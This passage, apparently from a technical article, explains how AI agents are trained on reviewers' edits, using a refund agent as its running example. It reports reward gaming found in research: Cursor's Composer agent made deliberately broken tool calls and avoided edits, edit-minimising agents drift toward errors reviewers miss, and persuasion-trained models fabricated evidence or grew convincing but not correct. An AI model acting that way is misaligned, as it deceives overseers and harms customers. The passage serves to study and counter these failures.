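where t is the number of the current round, N is how often that model has had a turn, and α sets how much to explore. Say that after 55 rounds, one model has an average cost of 0.30 over 50 turns and another has 0.40 over 5 turns. With α = 0.2, their values are about 0.24 and 0.22, so the second gets another turn because its record is still too short to rule it out.

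The table shows the average number of edits divided by the length of the response, so lower is better.

| | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
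| Early ensembling | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Late ensembling | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, imitation did worse when it had only the weak user's partial edits, and for summaries it lost nearly all of its benefit. DPO did not get worse with partial edits, but on the strong user's summaries it did worse than no training. Models trained with DPO tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, and Misra and colleagues had to cut off the repetitions. This may be because the preference objective doesn't require the better response to become likely, as the example of $40 falling to 0.1 showed. Adding imitation does require it, which may be why early ensembling did so well on summaries.

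Misra and colleagues favour late ensembling because it had the smallest worst-case gap to the best method. However, the gap was 0.16 for both kinds of ensembling, and early ensembling did better in three of the four columns. The more useful finding is that either kind of ensembling was safer than relying on one signal, even when a different language model simulated the user during the test.

### Correcting errors or only marking them

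Reviewers can also mark an error without correcting it. *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) compared marking with correcting. Ten native German speakers, eight of them students of translation or interpreting, worked on machine translations of English TED talks. Each corrected 100 sentences, marked the wrong words in another 100, and chose between the two methods for a further 100.

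Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking one. People left only 3 sentences unchanged when correcting, but found nothing to mark in 273 (26%) when marking. They changed more than twice as many words as they marked, even though the translations were of similar quality. Some of this gap arose because people couldn't mark a missing word or wrong word order, but Kreutzer and colleagues also found needless edits to accurate, fluent sentences.

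Editors also missed errors of meaning that didn't make the German less fluent, especially when something more obvious was wrong elsewhere in the sentence. Kreutzer and colleagues call this the "telephone game" effect, after the game in which a whispered message changes as it passes down a line. In one sentence, the machine translation turned the program name "cadnano" into "Caboano", and the editor didn't fix it. In another, the speaker says "I look at the chemistry of the ocean today", meaning the present-day ocean. The machine translation applied "today" to when the speaker looks, and the editor changed it to "daily", which keeps the error.

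A model that imitates these corrections learns the surviving errors as if they were right. Markings don't avoid this, because the training method rewards every word that people leave unmarked. For each word in the machine's draft, it multiplies the log of the word's probability by 0.5 if nobody marked it and by −0.5 if somebody did, and maximises the sum. For a refund where the reviewer marks only the amount, this gives

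0.5 × log π(recipient) − 0.5 × log π($80)

Training would make $80 less likely, but the marking gives no hint that the right amount is $40.

Training on about 1,000 sentences, either corrected or marked, improved the translation model equally, lowering its translation edit rate against independent translations from 58.6% to 57.4%. Markings helped more for the same effort, because correcting only a fifth of the sentences took roughly as much effort as marking all of them and lowered the rate only to 57.9%.

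The gains are small, however, and marking words at random also lowered the rate, to 58.1%. So about two fifths of the improvement from markings may not have depended on which words people marked. Three bilingual people rated the new translations at least as good as the old model's in 64% of cases after training on markings and 65% after training on corrections.

In the refund queue, whether reviewers should correct an error or just mark it depends on the field. They should correct amounts, because typing $40 takes hardly longer than marking $80 as wrong and also supplies the right answer. Marking could save time on messages, where rewriting is slow and encourages needless edits.

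### When the correction changes an action

An agent keeps working after an edit, so a correction can be used in the current run, saved to a memory that the agent reads in later runs, or trained into the model's weights.

When a person changes an agent's action, the agent's history for the current run has to record the change. If the shop's software pays $40 while the history still shows a request for $80, the agent might tell the customer to expect $80, or treat the other $40 as still owed and propose a second refund. LangChain guards against this by default with a note to the model that a reviewer replaced its tool call. Adding the reason for the change would help the agent distinguish a general rule from an exception for one customer.

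An agent can apply a user's correction to other cases without retraining if it stores the correction in memory. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called PAHF that does this. The agent asks the user before acting if an instruction is ambiguous and its memory holds nothing relevant, and the user corrects it afterwards if the action turns out to be wrong. Both the answers and the corrections go into memory, where a new note can replace an outdated one.

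The users were again simulated. Forty of them asked an agent to fetch or put away things at home or in the office, and twenty asked it to choose one of three products or none. The agents learned the users' preferences and then took a test without feedback. The preferences then changed, and the agents repeated both steps. The table shows the percentage of test tasks they got right.

| | Household and office, original preferences | Household and office, changed preferences | Shopping, original preferences | Shopping, changed preferences |
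| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions before acting only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections after acting only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the household and office tasks, the agent that only asked questions did worse after preferences changed than an agent with no memory. Its notes recorded the old preferences as certain, so it stopped asking. Correcting the agent after it acted solved this problem, and adding questions to those corrections raised the final scores by at most a few points. The questions were more useful early on, when they prevented mistakes that the agent would otherwise have had to learn from.

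Liang and colleagues also prove a version of this result. When instructions are clear and a user's preferences change K times, an agent that never receives corrections can keep making mistakes for as long as it works, while one that updates its memory after its first mistake following each change makes only about K mistakes. When instructions are ambiguous, each well-chosen question with m possible answers divides the chance of an error by about m, so three yes-or-no questions reduce it to about an eighth.

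When an agent proposes a refund, a reviewer's edit gives it the same information as a later correction would, but before the payment goes out. If a shop starts refunding delivery charges, an agent with an old note that the shop never refunds them won't ask about them. A reviewer who adds the delivery charge to the proposed refund corrects both the payment and the note.

Training an agent on corrections raises a further problem, because each action determines what the agent faces next. If a model only copies an expert's examples, one mistake can lead to a situation the examples never covered, where more mistakes are likely. With a 1% chance of error at each step, a model can in the worst case average about one error per 10-step task, compared with 0.1 if errors didn't lead to other errors.

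DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), a 2011 method by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, addresses this by collecting corrections in the situations the learner itself reaches. The learner acts, and an expert states what it should have done at each point. Developers add these answers to the training data, retrain the learner and repeat.

A review step already does part of this, since reviewers correct the agent's own proposals, such as the $80 refund. But the corrected action is the one that runs, so the log never shows what to do after the agent wrongly pays $80. If the shop later lets the agent pay small refunds without review, the agent will sometimes make that mistake. The shop could prepare for it with a test copy of the payment system, where the wrong payment goes through and reviewers show the agent how to report and recover it.

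### Training on real users' responses

Most of these training experiments used simulated users, and feedback from real users is noisier. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) took feedback from two collections of real chatbot conversations. Training on the content of this feedback, not just on whether it was positive or negative, helped on short, human-written test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

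Code completion, in which a model suggests the next piece of a program, has produced clearer gains. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) at Tencent Cloud trained a model on the code that developers eventually left in place. When the model makes a suggestion, their software records the text before and after the cursor. Once the developer moves on, it takes whatever code now stands between those two pieces of text. Another language model trims this to what the first model should have suggested, and a further check removes unsuitable examples.

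With 50,000 examples, this form of imitation raised the share of suggestions that developers accepted from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months. Among users outside the company, the share was 25.0% with the old model and 37.6% with the new one. A model can raise its acceptance rate just by making fewer suggestions, and Dong and colleagues trained theirs to make none in some situations. But the share of all code that came from the model also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so making fewer suggestions can't explain the whole gain.

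Neither figure shows that the code was right. Dong and colleagues treat the developer's final version as correct because developers are responsible for the result, though they acknowledge that this version may be a temporary compromise. A developer who accepts faulty code without checking it also raises the acceptance rate.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains on acceptances and rejections instead of final versions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for making no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

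0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training on this reward therefore teaches the model to make a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) but had fewer bad ones to reject.

This kind of training needs users' responses to the current model's suggestions, because responses to an older model's suggestions don't show how users would react to the current one's. Cursor therefore releases a new version and collects fresh data every 1.5 to 2 hours. A shop with a few hundred refunds a day couldn't do that, so imitation, preference pairs or a written memory would suit it better.

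The definition of a rejection also matters. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open project modelled on Cursor's method, counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't accept it within 10 seconds. Under such a rule, a refund reviewer who spent 15 seconds checking a correct amount against the order would teach the agent that the amount was wrong.

Agents can also learn to avoid corrections without getting better at their work. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two cases from the training of Cursor's coding agent, Composer. The developers at first discarded every example in which the agent called a tool incorrectly, so on tasks where it was likely to fail, the agent learned to make a broken call on purpose to avoid the penalty. It also learned to ask the user questions instead of making risky edits, because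 code it didn't write couldn't lower its reward.

The developers fixed the first problem by counting broken calls as failures. They noticed the second because they were monitoring how often the agent edited code, and they changed the reward before that rate collapsed. A refund agent penalized for edits can similarly avoid the penalty by leaving the amount blank and asking the reviewer to fill it in. If the shop counts only changes to proposed amounts, its edit rate will fall while its reviewers do more of the work.

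## Training on edits from reviewers who were anchored or missed errors

Errors that reviewers miss are harder to notice than an obvious problem like a refund agent leaving amounts blank to avoid edits, because the log stores the missed errors as approved proposals. A model trained on the log can then learn these errors as correct.

### How missed errors distort the log

Suppose the shop's agent makes 1,000 proposals. The message is badly worded in 200 of them, and the recipient is wrong in 20. Reviewers catch 90% of the wording flaws but only 10% of the wrong recipients. For each kind of error, the number of corrections in the log is the number of those errors times the share that reviewers catch.

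| | Wording flaw | Wrong recipient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors in the proposals | 200 | 20 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 10% |
| Corrections in the log | 180 | 2 |
| Errors stored as approved | 20 | 18 |

Wording flaws are 10 times as common as wrong recipients, but the log contains 90 times as many corrections of them. If e₁ and e₂ are the numbers of errors of each kind and c₁ and c₂ the catch rates, the ratio of corrections is

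(e₁ / e₂) × (c₁ / c₂)

which here is 10 × 9. Collecting more edits doesn't help, because both counts grow in proportion.

The 18 approved errors affect the three training signals differently. A model that imitates final versions gets 18 examples of paying the wrong person and only 2 of correcting the mistake. Preference pairs leave out approvals, so both pairs about recipients are correct, but they are only 2 of the 182 pairs. A model trained on edit costs gets a cost of zero for 18 of the 20 wrong recipients. The guarantee that Misra and colleagues give for imitation allows up to 90% of the gap between the starting model and the ideal one to remain if reviewers make the full correction only 10% of the time.

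Repeated training makes the imbalance worse. Suppose that after each round, the model makes each error as often as it appeared in the reviewers' final versions. After two rounds, wording flaws fall from 200 to 2 per 1,000 proposals, while wrong recipients fall only from 20 to about 16. Corrections fall by 98%, from 182 to about 3, so anyone who looks only at the edit rate will think the agent is nearly perfect. If the model instead learns to always give the most common answer, it won't improve on recipients at all, because reviewers leave most wrong recipients uncorrected.

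Anchored corrections can be less harmful in the long run. Suppose the right refund is $40, the agent proposes $80, and reviewers correct only half the error, lowering it to $60. A model trained on those edits proposes $60, which reviewers lower to $50, and further rounds of training bring the proposals closer to $40. But this works only while reviewers keep editing. If they don't bother to correct differences of $10, they will approve the $50, and the agent will keep proposing it.

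A few mistaken verdicts can teach a model a bad rule. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", using another model's verdicts as the reward. Among 750 training questions, one of these models correctly named the capitals of 12 former states, but a strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model refused to answer 98% of questions about former states' capitals that it had known but never trained on, such as Yugoslavia's. It still named nearly all present-day capitals.

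To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance took a more lenient grader and changed only its verdicts on those 12 answers. The model then refused 5% of former capitals when the grader accepted all 12, and 90% when it rejected them all.

Wrong answers that a judge accepted had much less effect on new questions. The model mostly memorised them for the original question, and only about 9% of the effect carried over. So approving one payment to the wrong card may teach an agent little about other customers. Approving many errors that follow a pattern, such as always refunding the first card on file, is more dangerous because the agent can apply the pattern to every customer.

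### How avoiding edits can favour hidden errors

A model trained to minimise edits can improve its score by making fewer errors or by making errors that reviewers are less likely to notice. Suppose that in 100 cases, the agent can't work out which card a customer paid with and picks a wrong one. Reviewers catch 90 of the errors if it picks expired cards, which the review screen marks in red, but only 10 if it picks valid but wrong cards. Switching from expired cards to valid ones cuts edits from 90 to 10 and raises uncaught errors from 10 to 90, while all 100 proposals are still wrong.

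The agent doesn't need any intention to deceive. Training makes whatever drew fewer edits more likely.

A correct proposal would normally draw even fewer edits. But suppose reviewers needlessly change 12% of correct proposals of some kind, perhaps because the right amount looks unusual, and catch only 10% of the errors that look ordinary. Training that penalises edits then favours the wrong proposal, because reviewers are less likely to change it, even when the agent could have found the right answer.

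Training an agent only to avoid corrections can also leave the task undone. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, describe a simulated lander whose supervisor stops it when it descends too fast near the ground. When trained only to avoid being stopped, it learned to stay off the ground. It landed when training also kept it close to its earlier behaviour, which contained some useful information about the task. The same constraint would help a refund agent less if its earlier version already made the hidden errors.

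### Models that became more convincing but not more accurate

The following experiments show what can happen when training rewards a judge's approval, though none of them trained an agent on people's edits. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a language model answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without seeing the solutions, then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou also checked the answers against the solutions to measure how many were right, but did not use this check in training.

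| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers the judge accepted | 72% | 94% |
| Answers that were right | 21% | 20% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepted | 65% | 91% |

The wrong answers had become more convincing to other models as well as to the one that wrote them. A panel of three models from different developers accepted an answer only if all three agreed. It accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% after. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, accuracy rose slightly and the gap didn't widen.

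Zhou had deliberately stopped the model from reasoning step by step, which kept its accuracy low. With reasoning, it got about 84% right before training, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy after training was only about 9 percentage points. The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so an agent that gets 5% of refunds wrong can appear at most 5 points better than it is. But those wrong refunds are the ones reviewers are there to catch.

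The evidence from real people is about persuasion rather than approval. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicts how much a reply will change someone's political opinion. At each turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made open models 2.3 percentage points more persuasive. Across the experiments, which involved 76,977 people, the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the chatbots' claims less accurate.

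In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to play the prosecutor in historical London trials, rewarding them for raising a juror model's belief in the defendant's guilt. Training led the models to make up more evidence, with fabricated claims rising from about 1 to more than 6 per trial when the juror was sceptical. The trained models were also worse at recognising fabrications, so some false claims may have been mistakes rather than deliberate deception. As countermeasures, advice on acceptable arguments, a few honest examples and a penalty for misleading tactics worked better together than separately.

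Earlier studies reached similar conclusions, though one has a serious flaw. Williams, Carroll and colleagues reported in 2024 that training on simulated users' feedback could produce manipulation. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training on feedback produced answers that evaluators rated more highly but that contained more misleading language. The best-known experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported in 2024 that training on feedback made models better at convincing people who had only a few minutes to check an answer, but no better at the task itself.

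A later re-examination, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the software had cut the stories in one task so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The model that scored the answers hadn't seen the stories. With full stories, a newer model and some other changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. The re-examination covered one setting and didn't repeat the tests on people, and its authors accept that training on feedback can reward misleading answers. The results suggest a model is more likely to learn the task when both it and its judge have the facts. For the shop, that means showing both the agent and the reviewer the order.

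Human feedback doesn't always reward flattery either. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined 18,060 pairs of answers from a widely used collection. People preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In another collection, the gap was only 1.5 percentage points.

### Learning from edits of an older model's drafts

A team that switches to a better agent still has its old edit log, and collecting a new one takes time. Amazon's translation service had this problem with edits of drafts from its older systems. The edited versions had stayed close to those drafts, so they could be worse overall than a newer model's translations but still better in a few respects, such as following the company's style guide.

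Dhaipule and colleagues call these edits stale preferences. Training a new model to imitate them would teach it the old system's habits along with the corrections. Preference training with DPO only makes the edited version more likely relative to the old draft, so it may raise the probability of a translation that is worse than the new model's own.

Their method, StalePO, combines three parts. It lowers the probability of both the old draft and the edited version, but lowers the draft's more. If r_w is the log of the factor by which training has changed the edited version's probability, and r_l is the same for the draft, this part minimises

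σ(r_w) − σ(r_w − r_l)

This leaves out a scaling factor and the word-level term described below. Doubling the edited version's probability and halving the draft's gives 0.67 − 0.80 = −0.13. Halving the edited version's probability and cutting the draft's to an eighth gives 0.33 − 0.80 = −0.47. Both changes make the edited version four times as likely relative to the draft, but the second gets the better (lower) value even though it makes both versions less likely.

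That leaves open what the model should write instead. The next part therefore protects y_b, the model's own translation from before training, with the penalty

max(0, log [π_ref(y_b | x) / π(y_b | x)])

Halving that translation's probability adds a penalty of log 2, or about 0.69, while raising it adds none. Dhaipule and colleagues call this an anchor, but it is unrelated to anchoring in reviewers.

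For each word position, the last part of StalePO measures how far the model's probabilities for every possible next word have moved from their original values. For example, if two words were equally likely and training makes them 90% and 10% likely, the measure for that position is 0.51. A sentence's probability can miss such shifts because it is the product of its words' probabilities, so doubling one and halving another leaves it unchanged. The measure is meant to keep the model from overusing a few words.

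Dhaipule and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, on about 24,000 English–Hindi edits selected for improvements in style and punctuation. Another model then judged translations of 5,000 new segments on seven checks, including style, fluency, accuracy and terminology. The table shows the change in the percentage of segments that passed.

| Training method | Style | Fluency | Accuracy | All seven checks |
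| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | +2.0 | +12.1 | +1.5 | +1.8 |
| DPO | +1.0 | +0.7 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Lowering both versions only | +2.3 | +0.2 | −1.2 | +0.6 |
| DPO with protection of the model's own translation | +1.2 | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| DPO with the word-level measure | +1.4 | +1.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Lowering both and protecting the model's own translation | +15.4 | +16.9 | −6.4 | +7.4 |
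| StalePO | +20.9 | +16.5 | −5.4 | +14.9 |

No single part helped much, but two together produced half of StalePO's gain, so the paper's claim that all three are necessary is slightly too strong. Professional translators who judged 2,000 of the Hindi segments found a similar gain of 13.8 points on all checks. For English–Turkish, with 10,000 unselected edits, StalePO gained 4.6 points overall and 1.0 in accuracy.

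The loss of accuracy in Hindi shows the risk of training on edits that mainly concern wording. Dhaipule and colleagues say the model oversimplified some translations. The translators found a smaller loss, 3.5 points, mostly from minor untranslated passages. Amazon may accept that loss in exchange for better style, but a shop couldn't accept friendlier messages if more of them stated wrong amounts. Amazon doesn't disclose the starting pass rates, so we can't tell what share of the failures StalePO removed.

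StalePO suits edits that are worth learning from but shouldn't be copied. When a reviewer changes $80 to the correct $40, the shop should copy the correction. StalePO would instead lower the probability of $40 as well as $80, unless the new agent already proposed $40. The method also doesn't fix errors that reviewers missed. If the new model makes the same error, the part of the method that protects the model's own output also protects the error.

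### Why the better model can get the lower score

Teams often test a new agent by measuring how close its output comes to the final, reviewed versions of an old agent's proposals, which can favour the worse agent. Suppose the right refund is $40, the old agent proposed $80 and anchored reviewers settled on $60. A new agent that proposes $40 is $20 away from the reviewers' figure, while one that proposes $75 is $15 away and gets the better score.

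If reviewers change the old proposal to an amount that is a fraction w of the way from the right amount to the old proposal, any new proposal less than 2w of the way scores better than the right amount. When w is 0.5, that includes every amount between $40 and $80.

Dhaipule and colleagues found such a reversal in the Hindi test. They compared each model's translations with the post-edits using translation edit rate and BLEU, a score that rises as two texts share more short word sequences.

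| | Edit rate (lower is closer) | BLEU (higher is closer) | Change in segments passing all checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New model before training | 51.6% | 37.4 | – |
| Imitation | 50.2% | 45.8 | +1.8 |
| DPO | 50.4% | 39.1 | −0.4 |
| StalePO | 53.5% | 36.4 | +14.9 |

Imitation had a built-in advantage in the scoring because it trains the model to write like the post-edits. StalePO lost points for following the style guide. For example, it translated "enter" with the everyday word borrowed from English, where the post-edit used a formal Hindi word. The loss of accuracy may also explain some of StalePO's lower score, but the translators judged its output better overall.

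### Repairing the training data

The shop can start by treating an unedited proposal as correct only if the log contains evidence that someone inspected it. Suppose reviewers opened the order for 6 of the 20 wrong recipients and corrected 2. Leaving out the 14 unopened cases cuts the number of wrong recipients that the model learns as correct from 18 to 4. The drawback is that the training set is smaller and weighted towards cases that reviewers thought worth opening.

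Reviewers' explanations for their approvals would be weak evidence that they had inspected what they approved. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two AI answers and then justify their choice. On some trials, the justification page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice. People failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and their justifications were about as long as usual.

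The case for using this remedy on edit logs rests on reasoning alone, though robotics researchers have studied a similar problem. *MILE* (2025) models why a supervisor chooses not to take over from a robot, instead of applying a fixed rule to every uninterrupted stretch. *Q-OIL* (2026) found in simulations that different assumptions about when people intervene can change which training method looks best. A team that misjudges why its reviewers leave proposals unchanged could therefore choose the wrong method.

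Another remedy is to weight each correction by the inverse of its catch rate. The 180 wording corrections become 180 / 0.9 = 200, and the 2 recipient corrections become 2 / 0.1 = 20, which restores the true ratio. This remedy is also untested here, and it is unreliable for rare errors. If reviewers have a 10% chance of catching each of 20 errors, they catch none in about 12% of such batches, which leaves no corrections to weight. In another 13% they catch four or more, so the estimate is at least 40, double the true number.

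The catch rate is uncertain too. If reviewers catch 4 of 40 seeded wrong recipients, the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 23%, so the 2 corrections could represent from 9 to 50 errors. If one of those corrections was needless, it would also count ten times. Weighting doesn't remove the errors that reviewers approved, so the shop would also need stricter rules for approvals.

Adding audited cases to the training data supplies corrections that reviewers missed. Auditing takes a lot of work, because finding all 20 wrong recipients means checking all 1,000 proposals, while a random sample of 300 should contain about six. The shop could find more by auditing customers with several cards on file, but it should then keep those cases from dominating the training data. Yue and Vance's experiment indirectly supports adding audited cases, since changing the verdicts on 12 training answers largely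 determined whether the model kept or lost a whole category. Nobody has shown that a dozen audited refunds would have the same effect on an agent.

### Testing each new version

The shop also needs a test set with answers written by people who saw the order and the customer's message but no agent's proposal. If each answer takes a minute, 500 cases take more than eight hours, and someone has to revise the answers when the refund policy changes. The test set must stay out of the training data.

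Zhou's hidden check worked this way and exposed the gap the judge had missed. He also tested whether answering first would help a judge that was accepting 72% of wrong answers. Telling it to recalculate while looking at the proposed answer made no difference. When it had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted only about 1%, and using this judge during training prevented the problem from developing.

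That protection depends on the judge's own answers being correct. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), an expensive model praised a bug that matched its own misunderstanding of the task, while a cheaper model that could solve the task did not. On a task neither could solve, requiring the judge to answer first made its judgments worse. People who write the shop's test answers can likewise share a misreading of the refund policy, so two of them should answer a sample independently and settle any differences.

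After each round of training, the shop should measure surviving errors as well as edits, and count them by type. Yue and Vance found that overall accuracy and the share of refusals didn't reveal the lost category. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a medical model trained with a weak judge. Of the criteria the judge newly credited, the share credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65% during training. The shop could similarly audit the kinds of proposal that reviewers used to edit and now approve.

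Companies that train on users' responses already track more than whether users accept a suggestion. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports how much suggested code users accept and keep, and Jackson and colleagues run each new version of Cursor's agent through a set of tests before releasing it. But code that users keep can still be wrong, as can a refund that nobody reverses.

General audits may be too small to show whether the most serious errors have become rarer. In the example with two rounds of training, an audit of 300 reviewed proposals would find about 11 surviving errors before training and 4 afterwards, a clear improvement. But wrong recipients would account for about 5 of the errors before training and all 4 afterwards, a difference too small to tell from chance. To check recipients, the shop would do better to have a separate program compare every proposed card with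 the one that paid for the order.
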